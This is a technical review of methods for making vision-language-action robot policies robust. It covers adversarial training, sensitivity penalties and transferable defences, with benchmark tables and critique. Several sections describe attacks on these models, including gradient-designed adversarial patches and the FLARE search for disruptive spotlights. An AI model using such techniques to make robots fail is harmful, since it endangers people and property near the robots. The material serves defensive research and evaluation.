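The search uses projected gradient ascent. It starts from a random $\delta$ within the bound and computes, for each number in the chunk, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves each number by 0.01 in that direction and cuts any that pass the bound back to it. It stops after three rounds. Three steps of 0.01 cover only half the distance from −0.03 to +0.03, so a number that starts on the opposite side of zero from its worst value doesn't reach it.

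The network then trains on the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss under $\delta^*$, weighted equally. The ordinary loss keeps the policy from losing accuracy on the clean demonstrations. For OpenVLA, which outputs tokens, the search shifts each action before it is converted to a bin, and moves it no further than a neighbouring bin.

The camera image stays the same throughout. The network learns that slightly different movements are acceptable in the recorded state, but it never receives the image that a wrong movement would lead to, so it gets no practice at recovering from one. This is probably one reason the gains against action noise were modest.

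### Does the noise single out large errors?

Guo and colleagues offer several interpretations of the noise term. One is that it penalises outliers, the demonstrated actions that the network fits worst, because any mismatch is "amplified quadratically". A one-dimensional example can test this statement. Let $e = v_\theta - u$ be the mismatch between the network's output and the target, and hold the output fixed. The worst disturbance pushes the target directly away from the output, so with a bound of $r$ the loss becomes

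$$(|e| + r)^2 = e^2 + 2r|e| + r^2.$$

With $r = 0.03$, a large and a small mismatch change as follows:

| | Mismatch of 0.20 | Mismatch of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss without noise | 0.0400 | 0.0004 |
| Squared loss with the worst noise | 0.0529 | 0.0025 |
| Increase | 0.0129 | 0.0021 |
| Ratio | 1.3 | 6.3 |

The squared loss is quadratic in the mismatch $e$ even without the noise. The noise adds $2r|e| + r^2$, which grows only linearly with the mismatch. This raises the loss more for the large mismatch than for the small one, but reduces the ratio between the two losses from 100 to 21.

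The slope of the loss matters more for training because it determines how strongly each mismatch affects the weight updates. The noise adds 0.06 to the slope for every mismatch, raising it from 0.40 to 0.46 for the large one and from 0.04 to 0.10 for the small one. Small errors therefore get relatively more emphasis than in ordinary training. The same algebra holds for each number in a chunk, because the bound applies to each one separately.

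The calculation leaves out that $\delta$ also enters the network's input. If a small change in the input makes the output jump, the loss can rise by much more than the formula gives, and training will then smooth out the jump. This smoothing, which the paper also mentions, seems a better explanation for any benefit than the penalty on outliers.

### Changes to the input that should not matter

Changes to the images and the instruction get a simpler treatment. If a change $\omega$ leaves the task the same, the demonstrated action is still right, so Guo and colleagues train the network to produce the same velocity from the changed observation:

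$$L_{\text{in}} = \big\| v_\theta(A^\tau,\, \omega(o)) - u \big\|^2.$$

A gradient search then adds pixel noise of up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The approach depends on correctly judging which changes are harmless. Treating colour changes as harmless is risky because colour sometimes identifies the object. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) reports that robustness to illumination can leave VLA policies insensitive to colour.

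There are many types of input change, and the method trains on one type at each step. Choosing it is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. Each type of change is a machine, and its payoff is the rise in loss it causes, measured as the loss on the changed observation minus the loss on the clean one. The upper confidence bound rule picks the type with the highest value of

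$$R_i + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is the recent payoff of type $i$ on a standardised scale, $n$ is the number of training steps so far, $n_i$ is how often the rule has recently used type $i$, and $\alpha$ is 1.

Suppose that after 1,000 steps, image rotation has a payoff of 0.8 and 40 recent uses, while dead pixels have a payoff of 0.5 and 10 recent uses. Rotation scores $0.8 + \sqrt{6.91/40} = 1.22$ and dead pixels score $0.5 + \sqrt{6.91/10} = 1.33$, so the next step trains on dead pixels. Rarely used types get a larger bonus, so training returns to them and shows whether they still cause trouble.

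Subtracting the clean loss keeps the rule from favouring a type of change only because it was applied to difficult examples, much as the excess loss in *ProMix* does for groups of recordings. The subtraction doesn't help when a change makes the task impossible. If a type of change hides the object completely, its loss stays high whatever the network learns, and the rule keeps selecting it. The paper's pseudocode also gives the bandit the negative of the loss as its payoff, which, taken literally, would favour the least harmful type, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign.

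According to the pseudocode, each update takes about seven passes through the network instead of one. Three are for the action search, three for the image search and one for the clean data. The finished policy runs as fast as the original π0.

### Results under 17 perturbations

Guo and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO with five kinds of action noise, six kinds of camera fault, three changes to the environment and three ways of rewording the instruction. They compared it with a version of π0 trained on randomly chosen input changes (domain randomisation).

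| Success rate of π0 | Untreated | Domain randomisation | Guo et al.'s RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |
| Random camera noise | 51.4% | 64.1% | 93.8% |
| Image rotated by up to 20° | 73.3% | 85.9% | 94.4% |
| Colour jitter | 61.7% | 54.0% | 69.5% |
| Lighting | 94.3% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Constant action offset | 23.0% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
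| Gaussian action noise | 31.4% | 30.1% | 36.0% |
| External force | 37.1% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| Average of all 17 perturbations | 62.6% | 61.8% | 76.6% |

Average success rose by 14 points, and success without perturbation fell by only half a point. Nearly half of the gain came from two of the 17 tests, dead pixels and random camera noise. Over the other 15, the average rose by about 8 points. OpenVLA's average also rose, from 34.4% to 47.6%, and about half of that gain came from the same two tests.

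The gain for lighting was 1.3 points, which chance could produce even with 2,000 rollouts per figure. The test left little room for a larger gain, because the untreated π0 already did almost as well under it as under normal light. The test varied the brightness and direction of the light but not its colour. π0 scored only 79.6% on the light variants of LIBERO-Plus, which include coloured light. The colour jitter test, which changes each image's brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness by up to 40%, is probably more informative about difficult light. The treated policy still failed about three times in ten on that test. None of the 17 perturbations changes the texture of a surface.

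The only test of physics outside the robot is an external force, a simulated 200-newton push on the robot that lasts about five steps and recurs every 40 to 50 steps. The method added less than 4 points on this test. None of the tests makes an object heavier or more slippery.

Among the action noises, success improved most under the constant offset, the only one that stays within the training bound of 0.03. The test adds exactly 0.03 to every number. The uniform noise in the test reaches 0.04, and the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, ten times the bound. Success rose by 5 to 8 points for the four kinds of noise outside the bound. When action noise reached 5% of the range, the training raised π0's success rate from zero to 8.7%.

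BYOVLA, an existing method, leaves the policy unchanged and edits distracting regions out of the camera images while the robot works. It averaged 64.0% and took about 50 times as long per rollout.

### What each part contributes

Guo and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. The table shows averages for each group of perturbations, calculated from their results.

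| Success rate | Action (5) | Camera (6) | Environment (3) | Instruction (3) | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated π0 | 44.5% | 62.6% | 74.8% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| Action noise only | 52.8% | 62.0% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 64.8% |
| Input changes only | 48.5% | 87.0% | 74.0% | 77.4% | 71.7% |
| Both, without the bandit | 53.3% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% | 69.3% |
| Full method | 53.3% | 90.0% | 76.9% | 88.5% | 76.6% |

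Training against action noise accounts for nearly all of the gain on actions, and training on changed inputs accounts for most of the gain on camera faults. The bandit made no difference to the results on actions, as expected, since it only chooses among input changes. It added 14 points on camera faults and 10 on instructions.

The paper concludes that training for robustness to one kind of perturbation can also help with others. It cites dead pixels, where training on action noise alone raised success from 20.8% to 40.8%. But the same training lowered success under colour jitter, rotation and image shift by 8 to 11 points each, so average success under camera perturbations did not rise. There is better evidence that training on input changes helps with action perturbations. Training on input changes alone raised average success under action perturbations by 4 points, mainly because success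 under a constant offset rose from 23.0% to 37.0%.

The policy trained with domain randomisation did worse than the untreated policy when the environment or instructions changed. Guo and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to a few easy perturbations. This result shouldn't count against random variation in general, since Fei and colleagues raised OpenVLA-OFT's LIBERO-Plus score by almost 12 points by training on varied scenes without adversarial search. Guo and colleagues' domain-randomised policy also lacked the training against action noise, so its 15-point deficit doesn't measure the value of searching for the worst case.

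Lee and colleagues compared random and worst-case action noise more directly, on simulated arms with worn joints, drifting temperature or a heavy load. The worst-case noise had the same bound of 0.03, while the random noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.05.

| Average success, seven simulated faults | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 49.1% | 41.7% |
| Random action noise | 51.0% | 39.8% |
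| Guo et al.'s RobustVLA | 49.8% | 38.8% |

In this comparison, Lee and colleagues found no advantage in searching for the worst noise. With a heavy load, RobustVLA lowered success from 42.3% to 30.9% for π0 and from 44.1% to 38.9% for π0.5. With worn gears, however, it raised π0.5's success from 33.2% to 40.2%. Small disturbances chosen separately for each recorded chunk don't resemble a heavy load, which pulls the arm in one direction with a strength that depends on the arm's pose, or modelled gear wear, which depends on how the joints have just moved.

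### Trained for the worst case, scored on the average

There is a mismatch between how the method trains and how its designers judge it. Training looks for the most harmful noise and the most harmful type of change. But Guo and colleagues define robustness as the expected return over the uncertainty set,

$$J^{\text{robust}} = \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \Omega}\big[\text{return under } \omega\big],$$

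and report the plain average of 17 success rates. This average gives dead pixels and external force the same weight, although neither weight comes from any measurement of how often such faults occur.

The published numbers also allow a score based on the worst type of perturbation:

| | Average of 17 | Worst of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated π0 | 62.6% | 20.8% |
| Domain randomisation | 61.8% | 27.6% |
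| Action noise only | 64.8% | 36.3% |
| Both, without the bandit | 69.3% | 35.9% |
| Full method | 76.6% | 36.0% |

By this measure the method still clearly improves on the untreated policy, but training against action noise alone does just as well. The bandit and the training on changed inputs raise the average without helping in the worst case, which is Gaussian action noise for all three versions.

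Every test draws its noise at random at a fixed strength, so even 36.0% is not a worst-case success rate in the sense defined earlier. A search against the finished policy could find an offset or a lighting condition with a lower rate. The three gradient steps used in training don't provide a guarantee either, because they may miss a more harmful $\delta$ within the bound. The result supports a claim about average success, which was 76.6% in LIBERO over these 17 perturbations at these strengths.

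### Perturbations seen in training and new ones

A policy can do well on a perturbation because it was trained on the same kind or because it has become more robust in general. These explanations are hard to separate in *RobustVLA*, which uses the same symbol, $\Omega$, for the perturbations in training and in testing. *RobustVLA* names external force as a perturbation that was absent from training, but does not list which others were absent. The gain under external force was 3.7 points, compared with 73 for dead pixels.

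*STRONG-VLA* trains on some types of perturbation and holds back others for testing. Its two-stage training starts with mild corruptions, moves to severe ones, and finishes on clean demonstrations, without searching for the worst case.

| Success rate of OpenVLA | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction changes, seen in training | 47.1% | 68.1% |
| Instruction changes, new | 44.9% | 55.8% |
| Image changes, seen in training | 47.0% | 51.3% |
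| Image changes, new | 68.6% | 68.6% |

About half of the gain on instructions carried over to new kinds of rewording. Training gave a small gain on familiar image corruptions and none on new ones. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* describes a similar early result from image recognition, where training on harmful camera angles helped with known objects but carried over less well to new ones.

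*STRONG-VLA* also reports beating Guo et al.'s RobustVLA with π0 on four of five perturbations, two of them by less than half a point. The RobustVLA figures in that comparison exactly match those Guo et al. published, so they were probably copied rather than measured again. Small differences between the two set-ups could easily explain the closest results.

The owner of the packing table should therefore expect any claim of robustness to light to come with a list of the lights used in training, and the test should include at least one kind of light not on the list. If training varied brightness and direction, for instance, a coloured or flickering lamp would be a fair test.

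### Trials on a real robot

The largest gains come from a real arm. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as placing bread on a plate. Without perturbations, every policy then completed every trial. They perturbed four things:

- To change the environment, they added a neon light and irrelevant objects.
- To disturb the actions, they altered the motor calibration and interfered with the cable signals.
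- For the instructions, a speech recogniser transcribed people who spoke in dialect or in an unusual word order.
- For the cameras, they corrupted the images digitally, as in the simulation.

Over all four tasks, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 points higher than π0's. On the first task, picking up a blue bowl, they repeated the comparison with more demonstrations:

| Success under perturbation | 25 demonstrations | 50 | 100 |
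|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| Guo et al.'s RobustVLA | 92.5% | 92.5% | 95.0% |

Each figure comes from 40 trials, ten for each kind of perturbation. At 100 demonstrations, the 95% intervals are 48% to 79% for π0 and 83% to 99% for RobustVLA, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Extra demonstrations helped π0 a good deal, but going from 25 to 100 improved it less than adversarial training on the first 25 did. This is a strong argument for using the method when demonstrations are few, since it takes computing time instead of an operator's time.

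It is less clear how far the result extends. The environment trials mixed light with extra objects, so there is no separate figure for light, and the camera faults were the same kind as in simulation. Guo and colleagues left out external forces because these could damage the robot. Lee and colleagues measured much smaller gains on two robot arms with only their natural errors. They also tried π0.5 on bowls and plates in unfamiliar colours, where the untreated policy succeeded 16% of the time and the one trained with RobustVLA 36%. With 25 rollouts each, chance could explain that difference.

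### Moving a defence to another task

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, and a company that fine-tunes a separate policy for every task would have to repeat it for each one. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defence learned on some tasks can protect a policy for another.

They worked with adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to disrupt a policy when they appear in the camera's view. The patches and the original defence come from Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. A gradient search designs the pattern to make the visual encoder's output for the patched image as different as possible from its output for the clean one, and to disrupt the match between the image and the instruction. The defence retrains only the visual encoder, with the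 aim that both patched and clean images produce the output that the original encoder gave for the clean image. The search keeps redesigning the patch during training and regularly restarts from random noise, so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern.

To move the defence, Zhang, Yang and colleagues subtract the encoder's weights before the retraining from its weights afterwards:

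$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{hardened}} - \theta_{\text{original}}.$$

They then add $\Delta$ to the encoder of a policy for other tasks. This takes no further training, but both policies must have the same architecture and have started from the same weights.

Averaging the updates from two sets of tasks worked worse than using the better update alone. The two updates were almost perpendicular, and the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.71. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore scale the average up to the typical length of the original updates, which here means multiplying it by 1.35. Doubling it instead reduced success even without patches, to 76.8% on the Long suite.

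The table shows OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with patches in both cameras. The defences come from the Spatial and Object suites, except in the last row. In the last two columns, the attacker has redesigned the patches against the defended policy.

| | Goal | Long | Goal, redesigned patches | Long, redesigned patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22.2% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Update from Spatial | 87.2% | 68.6% | 72.6% | 34.6% |
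| Average of two updates | 76.6% | 62.0% | 61.4% | 28.6% |
| Stretched average | 95.4% | 79.4% | 81.2% | 46.6% |
| Trained on the same tasks | 96.2% | 85.2% | 85.4% | 43.8% |

The transferred defence was nearly as good as one trained on the tasks themselves. Redesigned patches weakened both defences, and the policies then failed more than half the time on the Long suite. Zhang, Yang and colleagues were right to run a new search, because testing only against the old patches would have missed this weakness, just as retesting a policy only on the settings that an old search found can miss other failures.

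They also ran 100 trials on each of four tasks with a real arm and printed patches. Average success was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with one. The transferred defence raised success with a patch to 45.8%, recovering just over half of the loss, and training on the target tasks raised it to 48.5%. They apparently did not redesign the printed patches against the defended policies, so an attacker who did might reduce success further.

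A transferred defence also covers only the attacks that its source covered. OpenVLA with the defence above completed 59.2% of the Goal tasks under the patches it had trained against, but only 2.0% under a second type of patch, which disrupts the network's attention. When the updates came from a broader defence, success against the second type rose to 71.8%. Some policies also did worse when no patch was present. For π0 on the Long suite, success without a patch fell from 81.0% to 75.8%. All of these attacks are deliberate patterns in the image, so it remains to be tested whether a defence against low sun or a new tablecloth can transfer between tasks in the same way.

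## Reinforcement learning with penalties on sensitivity

A policy that trains only on recordings gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts in a simulator and earns a reward when the task succeeds. If the gripper closes beside the bottle, the next image shows a closed gripper and an untouched bottle, and the policy can try again. When a second attempt leads to completing the task, training makes that recovery more likely. However, someone has to build the simulated scene, and the policy adapts to the simulator's physics, which may differ from the physics at the site.

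### Training against an opponent

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained a robot's policy together with an opponent, a second network that pushes on chosen points of the robot, such as its feet. The opponent's reward is the negative of the policy's. Training alternates between the two networks, so the pushes keep targeting the policy's current weaknesses.

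Applied forces can mimic errors in a simulator's physics because those errors often act like extra forces. Higher friction than expected, for example, resists motion as a push from the front does. Pinto and colleagues trained simulated running and hopping robots at one mass and friction and tested them at others. In most combinations, the policies trained against an opponent earned more reward than those trained without one.

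The opponent's strength has to be limited, because an opponent that is too strong makes learning unstable. In the extreme case, the policy never succeeds and so has nothing to learn from. The policies were tiny by VLA standards, with two layers of 64 neurons, and did not take camera images as input.

### Zhang et al.'s RobustVLA

Zhang et al.'s *RobustVLA* trains a VLA policy with reinforcement learning, adding random noise to the images and actions during training and two penalties to the loss. It has no adversary, so it is not worst-case training, whereas Guo et al.'s method of the same name is.

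The base policy is OpenVLA-OFT with add-on weights from RIPT-VLA, an earlier reinforcement-learning method. The program runs the policy $K$ times from the same start and compares each rollout's reward $r_k$ with the average of the others:

$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne k} r_j.$$

If two of four rollouts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success has an advantage $A$ of $1 - 1/3 = 0.67$, and each failure has $-0.67$. Training then makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely. Let $\eta$ be an action's new probability divided by its old one. The loss, known as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is

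$$L_{\text{PPO}} = -\min\big(\eta A,\; \text{clip}(\eta,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big).$$

Once a good action is 20% more likely than before, raising its probability further no longer lowers the loss. This keeps one lucky rollout from changing the policy too much. The reward is mainly for completing the task, with ten small terms for things like reaching intermediate goals and moving the joints gently.

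The full loss is $L_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha R_{\text{Jac}} + \beta R_{\text{smooth}}$, with $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.0005$. The sensitivity penalty measures how sharply the log-probability of an action $a$ changes with the policy's input $s$:

$$R_{\text{Jac}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\|\nabla_s \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\|^2,\; G_{\max}\big)\Big].$$

The cap $G_{\max}$ keeps the penalty from overwhelming the reward. But above the cap the penalty is constant, so it does nothing to reduce the highest sensitivities. Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient with respect to the language model's internal representation of the input, because using the pixels would take too much memory. If new lighting greatly changes that representation, the action can change a lot even when the penalty is small.

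The other penalty limits how far each round of training moves the policy's mean action $\mu$ from its value $\mu_{\text{old}}$ before the round:

$$R_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\mu_\theta(s) - \mu_{\text{old}}(s)\|^2\big].$$

Zhang and colleagues call this smoothness, but it compares two versions of the policy on the same input rather than successive movements, so it doesn't directly prevent a jerky arm. Jerkiness is a concern in this kind of training. *SmoothVLA* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a success-only reward raised OpenVLA's average jerk on LIBERO from 0.374 to 0.402 metres per second cubed.

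One version of the method also adjusts the noise after each round, based on a running average of the success rate. It raises the noise if the average is above 80% and lowers it if the average is below 60%. Action noise starts at zero and rises by at most 0.02 per round, so it can't exceed 0.22 in 12 rounds, although the stated maximum is 0.3. Training takes about 24 hours on one graphics card.

### The bound on lost return

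Zhang and colleagues justify the penalties with a bound on how much return the policy loses compared with an expert:

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{policy})] \le O\big(H L_r L_f^H\big)\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + (\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_N) + \lambda\epsilon_s + \sigma\sqrt{d}\,\big].$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $J$ | Total reward in a rollout |
| $H$ | Number of steps in a rollout |
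| $L_r$ | Most that the reward can change per unit of change in state or action |
| $L_f$ | Most that the physics can magnify a difference in one step |
| $\epsilon_{\text{offline}}$ | Largest difference between the starting policy's actions and the expert's |
| $\delta_i$ | Largest change in the policy's actions at update $i$, out of $N$ updates |
| $\lambda\epsilon_s$ | Sensitivity of the actions to the observation, times the largest observation error |
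| $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ | Upper limit on the average size of random action noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions |

The $O$ omits a constant that doesn't depend on the errors in the brackets. The proof tracks the distance between the robot's state and the state the expert would have reached. At each step, the action error adds to this distance, and the physics then multiplies the total by at most $L_f$. Over $H$ steps, an early error can grow by a factor of $L_f^H$.

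Suppose errors grow by 5% per step. Over 220 steps they grow by a factor of $1.05^{220}$, or about 46,000, so an error of a hundredth of a millimetre could become 46 centimetres. With seven action dimensions and noise of 0.1, the last term in the brackets is 0.26. If $L_r$ and the hidden constant are both 1, this term alone allows a loss of about 2.7 million. The reward for completing a task is only 1, so the bound is useless as a safety guarantee. In the experiments, the policy still completed 88.5% of its rollouts at that noise level.

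Zhang and colleagues also don't measure $L_f$, $L_r$ or $\lambda$ for any robot task, and some of these constants may not exist. If a bottle just inside the tray counts as a success and one just outside counts as a failure, a tiny change in state can switch the reward from 1 to 0, and no finite $L_r$ can bound that change.

The paper derives a much smaller bound for physics that shrinks differences between states, where $L_f$ is below 1. Tabletop tasks don't meet this condition. If the robot leaves a cup alone, two possible positions of the cup that are a centimetre apart stay a centimetre apart, so $L_f$ is at least 1.

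### Where the argument for the penalties fails

The bound contains the sensitivity of the policy's actions, but the penalty uses the gradient of a log-probability. To connect the two, Zhang and colleagues use the identity

$$\nabla_s \log \pi = \frac{\nabla_s \pi}{\pi}.$$

They argue that limiting the log gradient also limits the ordinary one, because $\pi$ is at most 1 and dividing by it cannot make the gradient smaller. This holds for a policy that chooses among tokens, but OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous actions, for which $\pi$ is a probability density and can exceed 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4. In seven independent dimensions the peak is about 16,000, so the ordinary gradient there can be about 16,000 times the log gradient.

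The penalty is still a reasonable measure of sensitivity. For a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean action $\mu$ and fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared log gradient (before the cap) averages $(d\mu/ds)^2/\sigma^2$, so lowering it makes the mean action less sensitive to the input $s$. But if the network can also change $\sigma$, it can lower the penalty by making its actions more random.

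A more basic problem with the argument for limiting updates is that its bound ignores the direction of each update. The bound uses $\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \sum\delta_i$ as the distance between the trained policy and the expert, which adds the length of every update to the starting distance. Taken literally, the bound is therefore lowest if no training takes place. Suppose the policy starts 5 millimetres from the expert's action and five updates each move it 1 millimetre closer. The true error is then zero, but the bound uses a distance of 10 millimetres.

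Small updates can still be sensible, since the advantages are estimated from a few noisy rollouts and a large step may go in the wrong direction. But small updates also limit improvement, and the right balance has to be found by experiment. The penalty doesn't reduce $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, the term for action noise, so it doesn't follow from the theorem that the penalty protects the policy against such noise.

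### Results under noise

Zhang and colleagues tested the policies on all four LIBERO suites, with 50 rollouts per task, or 2,000 for each kind of noise. They altered the images from both cameras in five ways, added random noise of three strengths to the actions, and combined image rotation with the weakest action noise. The eight baselines included π0 and several policies trained with reinforcement learning on recorded data. The table shows the two strongest baselines.

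| Success rate | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | Zhang et al.'s RobustVLA | With adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image shifted by up to 30% | 40.2% | 39.5% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| Image rotated by up to 30° | 75.1% | 79.0% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Colour jitter | 95.9% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Blocked patches | 95.2% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Patches of noise | 96.4% | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| **Average, image changes** | 80.6% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
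| Action noise 0.1 | 87.4% | 84.7% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| Action noise 0.2 | 52.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Action noise 0.3 | 20.7% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.8% |
| **Average, action noise** | 53.5% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| **Rotation and action noise 0.1** | 69.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.1% |

(The paper's main table gives 92.3% for colour jitter with adjusted noise, but its results for the four suites average 95.3%.)

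The gains over plain OpenVLA-OFT are small, at about 2 points for image changes and 1 point for action noise. Most of the gain on images comes from rotation. The method made no difference under colour jitter, which is the closest of these tests to a change of lighting.

The combined test has the largest gain, but most of it also appears with RIPT-VLA, which has neither penalty. Adjusting the noise added 3.4 points on average. Success on the Object suite rose from 68.2% to 82.0%, and the changes in the other three suites cancelled out. A second training run would show whether the Object suite gain is repeatable.

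RIPT-VLA differs from RobustVLA in more than the penalties. It rewards only task success, and the published version probably wasn't trained under the same noise. To isolate the effect of each penalty, Zhang and colleagues removed one at a time and tested the policy on the Goal suite with rotation and action noise. Success fell in both cases, but they show the results only in a graph and give no numbers in the text. In the main comparison, RobustVLA beat RIPT-VLA by 0.8 percentage points on that suite (83.0% against 82.2%), a gap that chance could easily explain with 500 rollouts each. The evidence that either penalty matters is therefore weak.

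In a separate test, a policy trained on the Goal suite received further training on individual tasks with rotation and action noise. RobustVLA raised success by 8 percentage points on opening a drawer and 16 on placing a bowl, while RIPT-VLA got worse with more training. With 50 rollouts per task, these gains would be 4 and 8 extra successes.

Penalties on sensitivity can help much more when an opponent chooses the noise. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such a penalty to an existing method for training a simulated running robot. The lowest return under three attacks on the robot's observations rose from −89 to 4,397, while the return without an attack fell from 5,666 to 4,786. Zhang and colleagues tested only random noise, so their results don't show whether their penalty protects similarly against such attacks.

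### Lighting and texture tested directly

A penalty on all sensitivity has an obvious risk, because the policy should respond when the target moves. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, treat the two kinds of change separately. For each training image $o$, they make one version with a different background and no irrelevant objects, $o_{\text{same}}$, and another with the target in a different pose, $o_{\text{moved}}$. The loss is

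$$L_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\, D(o, o_{\text{same}}) - \beta \min\big(c,\, D(o, o_{\text{moved}})\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action distributions for the two images. The policy is penalised for reacting to a new background and rewarded, up to a limit $c$, for reacting to a moved target. The last term asks only for a different action, so the policy still has to learn the right one from the task reward.

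The test task was to put an object on a plate in the ManiSkill3 simulator. Training used 16 table textures and one fixed lighting set-up. The tests used five new textures and 20 new lighting set-ups. Each result is the average of three runs of 128 rollouts.

| Success rate of π0.5 | New texture | New lighting | New target pose | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 63.5% | 28.5% | 56.5% | 36.5% |
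| With the background term | 72.9% | 44.6% | 67.9% | 50.0% |
| With the moved-target term | 64.0% | 33.5% | 53.3% | 41.1% |
| With both | 80.2% | 51.7% | 69.4% | 50.2% |

Success under new lighting rose by 23 points although the lighting never varied in training, so learning to ignore backgrounds evidently helped with other harmless changes too. The background term accounts for most of the gain. For OpenVLA, the full method raised success from 72.1% to 80.5% under new lighting and from 87.0% to 94.5% with new textures. π0.5 still failed almost half the time under new lighting. Making the altered images requires knowing which pixels belong to the robot, the target and the plate. The simulator supplies this information, but real camera images would need a segmentation program to identify those pixels.

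In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) trained two policies with PPO on LIBERO's Spatial suite and tested them on LIBERO-Plus. Their version of PPO has a critic, an extra output that estimates future reward. In the last column, the critic trained on images blended with random photographs.

| Success rate | Before PPO | Plain PPO | Altered images for the critic |
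|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, unchanged tasks | 78.8% | 93.2% | 98.0% |
| π0.5, light | 83.6% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| π0.5, texture | 89.2% | 95.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, sensor noise | 12.8% | 40.7% | 67.8% |
| GR00T N1.5, unchanged tasks | 42.0% | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, light | 31.5% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, texture | 41.2% | 90.4% | 87.3% |
| GR00T N1.5, sensor noise | 23.4% | 50.4% | 59.3% |

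Plain PPO, with no penalty on sensitivity, produced nearly all the gain in success under changed light and texture. But success on the unchanged tasks rose by about as much, so the policies may just have become better at the tasks. The altered images helped mainly with sensor noise. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

Giving the altered images to the part of the network that chooses actions cut π0.5's success on the unchanged tasks to 11% or less. The policy had practised on clean images, so the update compared its action probabilities for two different images. Grooten and Vanschoren think this made PPO clip too many of the updates. Changing the lamps in the simulator during practice would avoid this mismatch when training the policy itself on changed lighting, because the policy would act on the same images it later trains on.

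After training with plain PPO, π0.5 had a success rate of 95.9% under new light in one study and 28.5% in the other. The studies used different tasks, lights and simulators. Grooten and Vanschoren's policies also have a wrist camera, while Peng and colleagues' have only a third-person view. A success rate in one set-up is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another.

Neither study changes the physics, and Zhang and colleagues leave such changes to future work. Penalising sensitivity could make a policy worse at handling them, because the policy has to respond to small differences in the image, such as the slight sag of an arm holding a heavy bottle.

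## Checking what the hardened policy has lost

Training a policy to ignore changes in lighting can teach it to ignore information it needs. If the colours in every training image are random, the easiest way for the network to reduce its loss may be to stop using colour. This causes failures only when an instruction depends on colour, such as a request for the red bottle rather than the blue one, and most benchmarks include no such instructions. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (July 2026), Marino Watanabe, Takami Sato and Kentaro Yoshioka found a severe weakness to light, repaired it in a way that made the policy nearly colour-blind, and then found a better repair.

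### Searching for a harmful spotlight

Their search program, FLARE, adds one spotlight to LIBERO. The light hangs over a fixed point and shines at the centre of the workspace. FLARE varies its colour, intensity, height and beam width, and gives each setting the score

$$\text{score} = \bar{d} + 2\,d_{\text{end}} + 5 \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{fail}},$$

averaged over several rollouts. Here $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between the robot's hand and its position at the same step under ordinary light, $d_{\text{end}}$ is that distance at the end, and the last term adds 5 if the task fails. If the distances are in metres, a failure outweighs any deviation in the results. Eva-VLA's score compares the policy's commands, whereas this one compares where the hand actually goes, which is closer to the physical danger.

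FLARE uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting based on earlier results. After trying 50 random settings, it divides the settings tried so far into a more harmful group and the rest, and estimates where in the range each group is concentrated. It then tries a setting where harmful ones are common and the others are rare. The search stops after 300 trials, which take 4 to 14 hours on one graphics card. Each trial runs five of a suite's ten tasks, and successive trials alternate between the two halves so that the search doesn't settle on a light that disrupts only a few tasks.

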